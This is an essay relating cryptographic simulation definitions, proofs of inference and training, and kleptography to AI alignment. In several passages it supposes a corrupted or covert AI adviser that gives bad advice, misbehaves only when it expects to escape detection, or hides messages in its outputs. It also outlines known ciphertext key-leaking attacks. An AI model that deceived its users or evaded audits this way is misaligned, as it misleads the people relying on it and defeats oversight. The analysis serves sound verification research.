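# Role reversal between cryptographic simulation definitions and AI alignment

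## What does a simulation definition promise, and whom does it trust?

A simulation definition, also called a real-versus-ideal definition, is a standard way in cryptography of defining what makes a protocol secure. A protocol is a set of programs that several participants run on their own machines while exchanging messages, for example to hold an auction or agree on a secret key. The definition compares the protocol with an imagined version of the same task, in which a perfectly trustworthy third party collects everyone's inputs, computes the results and hands them back. The protocol counts as secure if every attack on it achieves no more than some attack on the imagined version. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, traces the approach to 1987 work by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson.

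Simulation definitions assume that honest participants run the right programs and that the attacker comes from outside. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, often starts instead from the worry that the system whose behaviour people want to specify may itself be what they need protection from. Whether simulation definitions still work when the roles are reversed depends on their exact wording and on what they assume is trustworthy.

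### Two worlds and an observer

Encryption is the simplest case. An attacker may already know something about a message, such as that it is in English, so a definition of security should cover only what the attacker learns from the ciphertext. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on simulation proofs, explains a definition that compares an attacker who holds the ciphertext with one who has only the message's length and the same background knowledge. If the second attacker can guess any fact about the message almost as well as the first, the ciphertext revealed nothing.

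To prove this, the cryptographer constructs an attacker that works without the ciphertext. This new attacker is a program that encrypts a string of zeros of the right length, gives the result to the original attacker, which normally receives a real ciphertext, and outputs whatever answer comes back. If the original attacker did noticeably worse on zeros than on the real message, it could be used to tell the two encryptions apart, which a secure encryption scheme rules out. A program that imitates an attack in this way, without the information the real attacker receives, is called a simulator.

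For tasks with several participants, a simulation definition compares a real world with an ideal world. In the real world, honest parties run the code that the protocol prescribes. The adversary is a program with some control over the network, and it may also take over some of the parties. A party openly under its control is called corrupted. In the ideal world, the parties pass their inputs to an imagined trusted party, the ideal functionality, which computes the outputs and so serves as the specification of the task. The attacker in the ideal world is the simulator, which has only what the functionality releases. Another program, the environment, represents everything else, including human users and other protocols on the same network. It supplies the inputs, sees the outputs, exchanges messages with the attacker and finally outputs a single bit, its guess about which world it is in.

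Older definitions already had most of this. *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols*, the paper whose framework Canetti extended, describes the common aim as making a secure protocol "just as good" as the idealised process. In that framework, the environment in effect hands out inputs before the run and collects outputs after it. Canetti's version, universal composability (UC), lets the environment and the adversary exchange messages at any moment during the run. The simulator therefore has to reply to the environment as the run proceeds, and it cannot rewind the environment to change an earlier reply.

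Write π for the protocol, F for the functionality, A for the adversary, S for the simulator and E for the environment, and let EXEC stand for the bit that E outputs at the end. Then π UC-emulates the ideal process for F if:

**for every efficient A there is an efficient S such that, for every efficient E, EXEC(π, A, E) ≈ EXEC(F, S, E).**

"Efficient" means running in polynomial time. The sign ≈ means that the probability of a 1 differs between the two worlds by a negligible amount, meaning that for any exponent c, the gap drops below n^(−c) once the security parameter n (roughly the key length) is large enough. Künnemann, Patrignani and Cecchetti illustrate why both relaxations are necessary in *Computationally Bounded Robust Compilation and Universally Composable Security* (2024), using Canetti and Fischlin's scheme for committing to a single bit. A random string σ is public. To commit to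 0, a party sends a pseudorandom string of the same length; to commit to 1, it sends such a string combined bit by bit with σ. An attacker with unlimited time can learn the bit by checking whether the message is one of the possible pseudorandom strings, but an efficient attacker cannot feasibly do so.

The quantifier over S comes after A and before E, so a proof may tailor the simulator to the attack, but the same simulator must work in every environment. Canetti's 2018 revision shows that letting the simulator also depend on the environment does not weaken the guarantee in this framework, because one universal environment can take the code of any other as input and run it. In earlier versions of the framework, which measured running time differently, the two notions were not equivalent. The quantifier over adversaries can also be dropped. The hardest adversary to simulate is a "dummy" that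 only relays messages for the environment, since the environment can then run any attack itself.

### A sealed-bid auction

Suppose Alice and Bob each submit one sealed bid, a whole number, and both bids become public at the end. The functionality for this task takes Alice's bid and reveals to the adversary only that it has arrived. It then takes Bob's bid and announces both. A careless protocol might have Alice's program send her bid to Bob unencrypted. An adversary who has corrupted Bob can then have him bid exactly one more than Alice. Lindell uses an auction in which the cheat bids exactly $1 more to illustrate what cryptographers call independence of inputs.

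Bob's bid depends on Alice's, but this flaw is surprisingly hard to state without an ideal world. The announced result is correct for the bids the two parties submitted, and although Bob knows Alice's bid by the end, the rules entitle him to. Comparing the real and ideal worlds reveals the dependence.

The environment draws Alice's bid a at random from 1 to 10, gives it to Alice, and tells the attacker nothing about it. After the announcement, the environment outputs 1 if Bob's bid b equals a + 1, and 0 otherwise. In the real world b always equals a + 1, so the environment outputs 1 with probability 1. In the ideal world the simulator must give the functionality a bid for Bob before the functionality reveals Alice's, so b is independent of a. Any fixed b equals a + 1 for at most one of Alice's ten possible bids, so the environment outputs 1 with probability at most 0.1. Its advantage in telling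 the worlds apart is therefore at least 0.9, whatever the key length. Because the definition requires a simulator for every adversary, this one attack is enough to show that the protocol is insecure.

Having both bidders commit to their numbers before revealing them may not fix the problem. Some commitment schemes hide Alice's number but still let Bob turn her commitment into a commitment to a number one higher, without learning either number, and then open his after she opens hers. The same environment detects this attack with the same advantage, because it checks only the relation between the bids. Canetti lists commitment among the tasks whose original definitions cryptographers later had to strengthen for similar reasons.

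The simulator could cheat in one way, by also corrupting Alice in the ideal world, reading her bid, and having Bob bid one more. Canetti prevents this by letting the environment ask which parties are corrupted, so it would detect that Alice was corrupted only in the ideal world. Otherwise, an attack that corrupts nobody in the real world could count as harmless because some ideal-world attack that corrupts everybody has the same effect.

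### Why cryptographers value the definition

The main benefit of this strictness is the composition theorem. Suppose a large protocol uses an ideal functionality as a subroutine, perhaps many times at once, and a smaller protocol UC-emulates that functionality. Every call to the functionality can then be replaced with a run of the smaller protocol, and no efficient environment can distinguish the two versions. Any attack on the resulting system, including one that combines information from all its parts, translates into an attack on the version that uses the ideal functionality.

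Security does not normally carry over like this. *GNUC* (Hofheinz and Shoup, 2011), which presents an alternative to Canetti's framework, gives the example of textbook RSA encryption with exponent 3. A single use may be secure in a weak sense. But if three people encrypt the same message under three different keys, an eavesdropper can combine the ciphertexts to get the cube of the message as an ordinary whole number, then take the cube root. Some zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier of a statement while revealing nothing else, also lose their security when several run at once.

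With the theorem, a designer can split a complex task into parts and prove each part secure separately. Canetti puts more weight on the guarantee holding in settings the designer never considered, including a network where an attacker coordinates unknown protocols.

This strength comes from the condition "every efficient E", which already includes every larger system into which anyone might put the component. The theorem is proved by contradiction. If some environment could tell the assembled system, which contains t copies of the small protocol, from the ideal one with advantage ε, then replacing the copies with ideal ones one at a time would give at least one replacement that contributes an advantage of ε/t or more. A new environment could run the rest of the system internally and use that replacement to distinguish a single copy of the small protocol from its functionality, which the assumption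 about the small protocol rules out.

It also works only if the rest of the system is efficient enough to fit inside E. Canetti reports a counterexample by Prabhakaran and Sahai that uses a functionality no efficient program can compute. A simple protocol emulates one copy of it, but a larger protocol that uses two copies always outputs success with the ideal functionality and almost never does with any efficient substitute. The guarantee therefore places a condition on the specification as well as on the code. It also depends on details of the model. Hofheinz and Shoup argued that the theorem, strictly speaking, failed in the 2005 version of UC, because an adversary might be unable to tell which program a party was running. Their objections exposed no gap in the security proof of any existing protocol, and the 2018 revision requires protocols to let the adversary look up which machines belong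 to which run.

### What the definition takes on trust

The guarantee covers every efficient attacker and every efficient environment. It holds only under assumptions about the parties on the other side.

One assumption is that honest parties run the code they are supposed to run. In Lindell's account of the real world, the adversary may follow any efficient strategy, but the honest party "follows the instructions" of the protocol. Canetti's model builds this into its execution rules. When the environment calls a party of the protocol under test, the model sets that party's program to π. A machine in the model can even learn the program of another machine that sends it a message, and act on it. Real networks don't provide these guarantees. If someone has secretly altered Alice's program, the definition no longer describes the machine she is using, and cryptographers have had to develop separate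 theories for that case.

The proofs also assume that each honest party's random choices are truly random and unknown to the adversary. In the repaired auction, suppose Bob can predict the random numbers that Alice's program uses to seal her commitment. He computes the commitments to every number from 1 to 10, sees which one matches hers, and bids one more. Lindell points out that a party choosing its coins non-randomly can be enough to break some natural protocols completely, even when the party deviates in nothing else.

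The honest parties also need private memory. The adversary sees only what the protocol sends it and what a party discloses when corrupted, so an uncorrupted party's keys and unsent messages stay secret. Canetti's framework can relax this assumption to model timing or power-consumption attacks. It treats leakage as a mild form of corruption, in which the party discloses some function of its internal state. But the analyst must specify that function in the model, and the basic mechanism covers leakage from only one process at a time. A physical device that runs several sessions may leak information about all of them jointly, and modeling that requires additional mechanisms.

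The definition relies most on the written functionality, since emulation guarantees correctness and secrecy only to the extent that the functionality provides them. If we change one line of the auction functionality so that it sends the attacker Alice's bid as soon as it arrives, the simulator can run the real attack, bid a + 1 for Bob and match the careless protocol exactly. The environment's advantage drops from 0.9 to zero. The protocol then counts as secure under the definition even though it leaks Alice's bid, and nothing in the mathematics shows that the altered functionality is a mistake.

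Cryptographers sometimes weaken a functionality on purpose. Lindell's two-party definition lets the attacker receive its output first and then decide whether the honest party gets anything, because in general no two-party protocol can guarantee a fair exchange of outputs. An encryption functionality typically reveals the length of the message. These concessions are reasonable, but someone has to make that judgment. Writing a functionality that is both achievable and worth achieving is hard even for small, well-understood tasks. In *Universal Composability is Secure Compilation*, Patrignani, Wahby and Künnemann (2019) describe the work as tedious and error-prone, and recall years of failed attempts at proofs for digital signatures and symmetric encryption.

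### When every party is corrupted

The guarantee protects honest parties, so it covers less as the adversary corrupts more of them, and nothing once all are corrupted. In the ideal world of Canetti's framework, once a party is corrupted, the standard functionality gives the simulator that party's inputs, lets the simulator replace them, and sends it the outputs meant for that party.

Suppose the adversary controls both Alice and Bob from the start. The simulator then receives everything the environment gives to either of them. It can run the real attack internally on those inputs and pass the exact results to the environment. No honest party remains whose output from the functionality could reveal a difference between the two worlds. The environment therefore has zero advantage in telling them apart, whatever the protocol and the functionality are. The careless auction satisfies the definition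 in this case, and so would a protocol that announced random bids.

Lindell therefore leaves the case where both parties are corrupted out of the two-party definition, noting that there is nothing to protect. The case does deserve study if the adversary can corrupt parties partway through a run, since the parties had secrets while they were still honest. Excluding it is otherwise sensible for cryptography, but it means that declaring a distrusted component corrupted is not enough to handle it. Some honest party must remain, and the guarantee will be about that party.

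### Where the boundary runs

A result from programming-language theory separates trusted from untrusted parts unusually clearly. A compiler translates a program from the language it was written in (the source language) to one a machine can run (the target language). The translated program then runs alongside other code, some of which may be malicious. Robust compilation requires that this other code can do no more to the translated program than some source-language code could have done to the original. In 2019, Patrignani, Wahby and Künnemann observed that this requirement has the same form as UC emulation, and matched the two item by item.

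| Universal composability | Robust compilation | How it enters the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Compiled program | Given |
| Ideal functionality | Source program | Given |
| Adversary | Surrounding code in the target language | Every one |
| Simulator | Surrounding code in the source language | At least one must exist |
| Environment | Record of observable events | Every one |

The 2019 paper was an outline. In the 2024 paper *Universal Composability Is Robust Compilation*, Patrignani, Künnemann and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove the equivalence, under some simple conditions, for perfect UC, where the two worlds must behave identically. Künnemann and colleagues extended the result to computational UC, where attackers are efficient and the two worlds may differ negligibly, and used it to machine-check part of the WireGuard networking protocol.

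The component sits inside a boundary, and the attacker is the context around it, meaning the code to which someone links the component. To carry out proofs in this style, the 2024 article had to add a module system to its programming language specifically to mark where the protocol ends and the attacker begins. Robust compilation covers every source program that the compiler accepts, but the code inside the boundary is always what the compiler produced from that program, never something the attacker supplied.

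Künnemann and colleagues describe the environment as trusted input and output and the attacker as the hostile network. This is compatible with Canetti's definition, in which the environment joins in attacks. The environment may choose any inputs, however awkward, and work with the adversary throughout, but it delivers Alice's input to Alice's own program and reads the output that her program returns. Attacks can reach the honest component only through its interfaces.

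In alignment, the AI system takes the protocol's place inside the boundary, as the component whose behaviour people want to specify. Its program comes from training instead of being written line by line to match a specification, and the system may behave like an adversary. The question is whether a definition that protects a trusted component from its surroundings can be turned into one that protects the surroundings from an untrusted component.

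## Can the AI be treated as one more corrupted party?

Simulation definitions have no fixed place for an AI system, so an analyst who applies one has to decide which part of the definition the AI stands for. The AI could be the protocol that outsiders attack, a corrupted party facing an honest user, or a party that people want to treat as honest even though nobody can vouch for its code. Cryptographers did not write their definitions with this choice in mind, so matching the roles to AI systems is interpretation rather than an established result.

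### Three roles for the AI

If the AI is the protocol, the guarantee protects its users from outsiders. Suppose a company's assistant reads job applications, and an applicant hides instructions to the assistant in a CV. Emulation would mean that the applicant achieves nothing that some attacker could not also achieve against an ideal assistant. It would also cover faults in the assistant itself. The definition assumes that the machine runs π, but not that π works well, because the analyst has to prove emulation. And because the environment can be any efficient program, an input that makes the assistant give terrible answers can count against it even if no tester would have thought of that input. But someone would have to specify the ideal assistant, which nobody knows how to do for most of what people ask of an AI, and then prove a theorem about billions of trained numbers.

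If the AI is a corrupted party, the guarantee protects the user from the AI. The definition assumes only that the AI's code is efficient, so nobody has to inspect or understand the AI.

The remaining role is the subverted party, whose owner expects it to run honest code that an adversary has secretly replaced. The guarantee would be that the owner and everyone who deals with the party get roughly the results the honest code would have given. This requires a correct version of the code to compare against. Cryptographers usually have one, because they can publish a specification of an encryption or signature program, but nobody has a second, correct copy of a trained model's weights.

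Treating the AI as a corrupted party looks attractive because it models distrust in the standard way and the composition theorem applies unchanged.

### What a corrupted party may still do

A corrupted party can still misbehave in the ideal world. Under the usual rules, which Aumann and Lindell describe in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, an honest party sends the trusted party exactly the input it was given. A corrupted party may send its input, refuse, or send "some other input of the same length". It also gets its output first and may then abort, leaving the honest parties without theirs.

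No protocol can stop a party from choosing which input to submit. A party that runs the honest program on a false input sends the same messages as an honest party who had that input, so the other parties can't tell them apart. Aumann and Lindell write x for the list of inputs the parties received and w for the list they submitted. A secure protocol computes the right function of w, which may differ from x.

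Aborting is also hard to prevent. *On Achieving the "Best of Both Worlds" in Secure Multiparty Computation* (Ishai, Katz and colleagues, 2010) explains that protocols designed for an honest majority can guarantee that everyone gets an output, but are completely insecure if the majority is dishonest. Protocols that tolerate any number of corrupted parties cannot guarantee an output if even one party cheats. The paper also proves that, for general tasks, no single protocol achieves the best possible security in both settings. A user facing one corrupted AI has no honest majority, since one party out of two is only half. Adding more AI advisers restores a majority only if most of them are honest, which is not a safe assumption if they are copies of the same model.

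An adviser that aborts withholds its advice, and the user at least notices. Changing the input leaves no such trace.

### An adviser who recommends the wrong candidate

Suppose a user has to hire one of two candidates, A or B, and asks an AI adviser which to choose. The ideal functionality takes a recommendation from the adviser and passes it to the user. In the real protocol, the adviser sends the user a single message over a channel that nobody else can read or alter. An honest adviser would rate both candidates and recommend the one with the higher rating.

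The environment gives the adviser a file on the candidates, and the adviser rates A at 0.9 and B at 0.2. But the adviser is corrupted and recommends B, so in the real world the user receives B. In the ideal world, the simulator runs the adviser's program internally on the same file, gets B as the output, and submits B to the functionality as the adviser's input. The functionality passes B on, and the user again receives B.

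Knowing the ratings does not help the environment tell the real world from the ideal world. Suppose it outputs 1 whenever the user receives the lower-rated candidate. It then outputs 1 with probability 1 in both worlds, so its advantage is zero. Every other environment also has zero advantage, because the simulator copies the adviser exactly. The protocol is therefore perfectly secure, even though the user is about to hire the candidate rated 0.7 lower.

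In the sealed-bid auction, the environment could detect Bob's cheating because no ideal-world attacker could make his bid depend on Alice's. Here, though, any ideal-world attacker can submit B.

The definition still rules out some protocols. Suppose the functionality also copies the recommendation to a log that auditors read, but the protocol has the adviser send separate messages to the user and the log. A corrupted adviser can then send B to the user and A to the log. An environment that outputs 1 when the two differ does so with probability 1 in the real world and probability 0 in the ideal world, where the functionality accepts one recommendation and copies it to both. The environment's advantage is 1, so the protocol is insecure. To meet the definition, a protocol has to ensure that the user and the log receive the same recommendation, even if it is a bad one.

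Asking for more information doesn't solve the problem. The functionality could take both ratings and announce the candidate with the higher one, but the adviser can then submit false ratings of 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B, and the functionality will correctly compute their maximum and announce B. It could also require the reasons behind the ratings, but if those come only from the adviser, the adviser can falsify them too.

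Aumann and Lindell's own proposal was for covert adversaries, which are willing to cheat but don't want to get caught, much like an AI that misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it. A protocol has an "ε-deterrent" if the honest parties catch any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. In their construction, one party prepares two encrypted copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to check it, which gives ε = 1/2. Ten copies give 9/10. But even ε = 1 would not deter an AI from giving bad advice, because bad advice never counts as cheating. Cheating, in their sense, means achieving something that the ordinary ideal world rules out, and that world lets a party submit any input it likes.

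### Containing a party and aligning it

Treating the AI as a corrupted party limits what it can learn and how it can affect the user's results. The functionality sets these limits, and a protocol that emulates the functionality enforces them even if the AI is hostile. For example, an AI adviser can't learn the user's private salary ceiling from the protocol if the functionality doesn't pass it on. If two advisers submit recommendations separately, neither can tailor its answer to the other's. These protections are especially useful when an AI works near private files.

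Aligning the adviser would mean getting it to recommend A. The definition does not constrain the recommendation, because it is the adviser's input, and simulation definitions let parties choose their own inputs. This is usually the right approach in cryptography, since bidders may bid whatever they like and a voting protocol should not reject foolish votes. But people consult an adviser because they want a good input.

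An analyst can limit the damage by narrowing what the functionality accepts. An adviser that can only answer A or B controls one bit, though in this example that is enough to get B hired. An adviser that writes a report of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 controls about 16,600 bits. Restricting the output gives a bad adviser fewer ways to steer the user, but it also limits how much a good adviser can explain.

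The composition theorem does not guarantee good advice either. Suppose ten thousand companies use the same adviser. The ideal version of the system has ten thousand functionalities, each passing on what it receives, and the definition allows one adversary to control all the corrupted advisers. If that adversary makes them all recommend the worst candidate on the same day, the simulator can submit the same recommendations. The theorem guarantees that the companies are no worse off than in an ideal world where this also happens.

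### Letting the functionality compute the answer

One reply is that the functionality should work out the right answer itself. Suppose the company has decided to hire whichever candidate scored higher on a published test. The functionality can look up the scores and output the winner's name without any input from the AI, so a corrupted AI has nothing to falsify. Any protocol that emulates this functionality must give the user the right name or, if the AI aborts, no name.

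The AI can be treated as one more corrupted party if someone can write down the function to be computed. But then the AI only does the work of computing it, because the people who wrote the function have already made the judgments. For some questions, a prover can show that an answer is correct regardless of which program found it, but that is a different guarantee. For much of what people want from an AI adviser, they have neither a function nor a way to prove answers correct.

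The model itself is a function that is always available, however complicated the task. Its weights and the rules for running it, including any random choices, determine an output for every prompt. So an analyst can define a functionality that returns whatever model M outputs on prompt x, and cryptographers know how to enforce it on a provider. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that prevents it from changing them later. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. The user relies on soundness, the guarantee that no prover, however it behaves, can make the verifier accept a false claim except with small probability.

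In such a proof of inference, the untrusted party is the provider running the model. The model serves as the specification.

### What proofs of inference certify

Users have good reasons to want these proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money without users noticing, such as running a smaller model, storing the weights at lower precision, skipping layers or cutting the reasoning budget.

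Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose a scheme that detects such substitutions cheaply by checking a small random part of the computation. It works as follows:

1. At the end of training, someone publishes a commitment to the correct weights.
2. For each query, the server sends its answer and a commitment to the trace, the list of values that every artificial neuron took during the computation.
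3. The client sends a random challenge, which selects a path through the network from an output neuron back to the input.
4. The server reveals the weights and neuron values needed to check that path, with short proofs that they match the commitments.
5. The client recomputes each neuron on the path from the neurons feeding into it, and accepts if all the values agree.

The server is the adversary, and the strength of the scheme's guarantee depends on how the server cheats. Anchuri and colleagues' main theorem covers a server that runs a different model and commits to the trace that model actually produced. If two models with different outputs nearly always have different traces, and the random check nearly always detects the difference, the server will nearly always fail. The experiments supported both conditions. Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and its chat-tuned version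 differed measurably on every path tested, despite having very similar weights.

A cleverer server might run one model and forge a trace to fit another. When the researchers tried this by numerical optimisation, none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing, but they did not prove that such attacks must fail. It remains an open problem whether this approach is sound for language models when the server can invent any answer and any trace. Such a server could confine its deception to one neuron in a layer of N neurons, and a single random path would find it with probability at most 1/N. Llama-2-7B has layers at least 4,096 neurons wide, so a client would need about 2,840 independent paths for even a 50% chance of detecting this attack.

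In exchange, the scheme is fast. On a consumer graphics card, committing to a Llama-2-7B trace took 5.8 milliseconds, and checking a proof of about 3.4 megabytes took 12.44 milliseconds. zkLLM, an earlier system that proves every step of the computation, took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for the same model, though its proof was only 183 kilobytes.

Complete proofs have also become much more practical. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) proves every step of the computation for Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one graphics card. Across its tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The guarantee holds however the server cheats, with a soundness error of 2^(−103). The proof is not zero-knowledge, so Solberg recommends the system for models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference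 for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which keeps the weights secret. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles a model with about 400 billion parameters, but by default it checks only one token per proof.

Checking which model ran takes some care because ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and with how the server batches requests. Solberg therefore proves an exact integer version of the model instead. On a standard text collection, that version's most likely next token matches the ordinary version's at 86.3% of positions. The proof covers only the integer version, so it is meaningful only if the provider serves that version.

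None of this changes the adviser's recommendation. Suppose the adviser is a model whose committed weights produce B when given the file on the two candidates. An honest provider can produce a valid proof that B is the model's answer. If an engineer notices the bad recommendation and changes it to A, the provider can no longer produce a valid proof, and stronger soundness only makes the system more reliable at rejecting the better answer.

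Researchers in this field acknowledge the limitation. Anchuri and colleagues restrict their work to inference "from an already correctly trained model". Song says that FlashProve-Next does not protect against "the model itself strategically shortening its chain of thought", or ensure that what external tools return to the model is true. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) say that a valid proof certifies that the encoded relation holds, given the proof system's security assumptions. For inference, the relation is that these weights and this prompt produce this output.

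The proofs do make other evidence about a model more useful. Anchuri and colleagues mention "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and gives customers a biased one. If the auditor and the customer both check proofs against the same commitment, the provider can't use a different model for each. But the assurance that the model is fair still comes from the audit.

### What proofs of training certify

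A proof of inference takes the model as given, so it leaves open where the model came from. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a way for a trainer to show that a model came from the data and training procedure the trainer declared. They assume that the trainer is malicious, controls the training scripts, data, memory and storage, and can collude with the program that writes the certificate. They also assume that the verifier is trustworthy and knows the model's state at the start of training.

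Training consists of many small updates to the weights, each computed from a batch of data. For each update, the system records a fingerprint of the weights before and after, along with hashes (short digests) of the data and of the optimiser's internal state. It computes the fingerprint by multiplying the weights by fixed random-looking matrices, which makes it hard to change only a few weights without changing the fingerprint. Each record links to the one before it. The system also reruns a random sample of the updates (1% in the main tests) to check that the declared procedure leads from one state to the next.

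Sampling works because a trainer usually needs many dishonest updates to achieve much. If repeating sampled updates were the only check, and it exposed every dishonest update in the sample, a single dishonest update would escape 99% of the time, but 300 would all escape only about 5% of the time. In the experiments, the system almost always detected training data that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

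On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Cryptographic proofs of the full computation add far more overhead. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning, on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Liu and Sharma's method has less overhead partly because its security proof makes an additional assumption, that the trainer cannot forge the output of whatever signs the records. In theory, a program that cryptographically proves its own execution could do the signing. The fast implementation instead uses deliberately obscured software on the trainer's machine, so the guarantee depends on the trainer being unable to copy, alter or imitate that software.

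A valid certificate is strong evidence about the data and the updates. It can show that a trainer didn't secretly train on a test's answers, which was one of Liu and Sharma's main aims. But the trainer declares the update rule, and the system accepts any self-contained rule. Suppose the adviser learned from ten years of decisions by managers who preferred candidates like B, or from a training objective that rewarded recommending clients of a particular agency. If the trainer declared the data and the rule honestly, every record will pass verification, but the adviser will still recommend B.

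An auditor can instead check what the model does. With *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor chooses a scoring rule, such as prediction error or performance on a safety test. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test inputs, then proves the committed model's score on them without revealing the weights. The system assumes a malicious trainer and an auditor who follows the rules but may try to learn the weights. For 512-token inputs, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

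This comes closer to evidence that the adviser is good, because the auditor can define "good" in the scoring rule. The order of the steps also prevents the trainer from tuning the model to the test inputs. For the hiring adviser, the auditor might choose a thousand past cases and require the model to pick the better candidate in 95% of them. But the auditor would first have to know who the better candidate was in each case, and the proof would cover only those thousand cases.

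## Has cryptography dealt with honest parties whose code the adversary wrote?

Since the 1990s, cryptographers have studied subverted parties, whose honest code an adversary has secretly replaced. *Kleptography* (Young and Yung, 1997) described the subject as using cryptography against cryptography. Its typical attacker is a manufacturer who sells encryption devices as sealed boxes. Such a device can hide its owner's secret key in its ordinary output, encrypted under the manufacturer's public key, and the owner sees nothing unusual. Someone who takes a device apart may discover the trick but can't read other owners' secrets, because the device contains only the manufacturer's public key, which can encrypt but not decrypt.

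Some cryptographers thought this threat was far-fetched until 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about the agency's surveillance.

### The Dual_EC_DRBG generator

One of the suspected cases was Dual_EC_DRBG, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long stream of random-looking bits that other programs use to make keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made it a standard in 2006. According to Threatpost, it was the default generator in BSAFE, a code library found in many encryption products. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reported that the leaked documents suggested the NSA had deliberately sabotaged it. In September 2013, NIST strongly recommended that people stop using it (NIST, 2013). The agency removed it from its draft guidance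 the following April, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014).

The generator uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but recovering that number from the result is infeasible. At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ and takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret number.

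Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number e for which P = eQ. From one output, that person can recover sQ by trying the 65,536 possibilities for the 16 bits the generator omits. Multiplying sQ by e gives sP, which reveals the next secret number and therefore every later output. Points chosen this way look like any others, so the public can't tell whether the designers knew e.

The suspected weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG was in the standard itself, so a company could implement it exactly as specified and still expose its customers. Most of the theory that followed instead assumes that the specification is sound and the adversary supplies a bad implementation of it.

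### Leaking a key through normal-looking ciphertexts

*Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) studies algorithm-substitution attacks, in which an attacker replaces a user's encryption program with their own. The attacker wants to read the user's messages without the user noticing. The paper turns each aim into a game in which a program tries to tell real ciphertexts from subverted ones. The program holds only the users' keys in one game and only the attacker's secret key in the other. The attacker does best when the program fails in the first game and succeeds in the second.

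Nearly any encryption scheme that uses fresh randomness for each message allows this. In outline, the subverted program does the following:

1. It encrypts the message in the normal way, with fresh randomness.
2. It applies a function to the ciphertext, using the attacker's secret key, to get a single bit. To anyone without that key, the bit looks like a coin toss.
3. If the bit equals the next bit of the user's key, the program sends the ciphertext. Otherwise it discards the ciphertext and starts again with new randomness.

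Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so the program needs two attempts per message on average. Leaking a 128-bit key takes 128 messages and about 256 encryptions instead of 128. The attacker collects the ciphertexts and computes one bit of the key from each. The attack works whatever the user writes, and the recipient decrypts every message normally.

For schemes in which different random values give different ciphertexts, Bellare and colleagues proved that even a test that knows the user's key and examines q ciphertexts has an advantage of at most q/2^d, plus the small chance of breaking the keyed function. Here d is the number of random values the scheme can choose from. With only 7 random bits, d is 128, so a test on a million ciphertexts has almost no advantage.

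The original scheme's security proof doesn't help, because it covers attackers who lack the user's key, and here the encryption program has the key. The defence is to use a scheme with unique ciphertexts, in which only one ciphertext will decrypt to a given message at a given point in the conversation. A subverted program whose ciphertexts always decrypt correctly must then send exactly what the honest program would have sent, so the attacker's advantage in the second game is zero.

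Bellare and colleagues call the underlying problem "the danger of choice". Their guarantee covers only the content of ciphertexts, so a program could still leak the key by varying when it sends them. By the same logic, any output with many acceptable versions can carry a hidden message, and an AI adviser's written report has far more acceptable versions than a ciphertext.

### Parties that deviate only when nobody can tell

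Cryptographers had already questioned honest behaviour within simulation definitions, without assuming that an outsider had written anyone's code. In *Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation*, Canetti, Feige and colleagues (1996) asked how far anyone can trust an uncorrupted party to follow instructions that others can't check, such as erasing a file or choosing a number at random. They distinguished three kinds of deviation. Non-erasing parties follow the protocol but keep records they should have deleted. Honest-looking parties may run any program that no outside test can tell from the prescribed one. Weakly-honest parties need only look honest to the other participants, so some other test might expose them.

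Besides keeping old files, an honest-looking party can secretly change how it picks random numbers. Suppose the protocol tells it to pick a random number r, and everyone knows a function f that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The party can instead pick a random s and announce r = f(s). If f only rearranges the possible values, r is still perfectly random, but the party also knows s, which an honest party would not know.

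The paper builds this distrust into its definition of security. A protocol π is secure if, for every adversary and every permitted variant π′ that the uncorrupted parties might be running, some simulator in the ideal world achieves the same effect. The usual definition fixes the honest parties' code, whereas this one requires security for any undetectable program they might run, assuming they do not collaborate with one another.

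The definition is very hard to meet. Canetti and colleagues showed that, if parties are honest-looking and the adversary chooses whom to corrupt while the protocol runs, no non-trivial protocol can be proved secure by black-box simulation, in which the simulator runs the adversary without looking at its code. The example with f suggests why. A simulator must invent a party's messages before it knows that party's input. If the adversary later corrupts the party, the simulator must produce a plausible record of how the party chose those messages. If the simulator announced r to fit one account, it may now need the s behind r to give a different one, and it can't compute that s.

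This left room for other proof methods and for adversaries who choose their victims in advance. Canetti and Ostrovsky (1999), in *Secure Computation with Honest-Looking Parties*, let every uncorrupted party deviate in any way, as long as the other parties do not catch it cheating. A limited number of other parties may be openly corrupt, as usual. They proved that the parties can securely compute any efficiently computable function if they have secure communication channels and one-way functions (functions like f) exist. Cryptographers had thought this problem hard, if it was solvable at all. An abstract of the paper gives the motive, which is that nobody can verify that most parties are totally honest, and a party can deviate with impunity if nobody can detect it.

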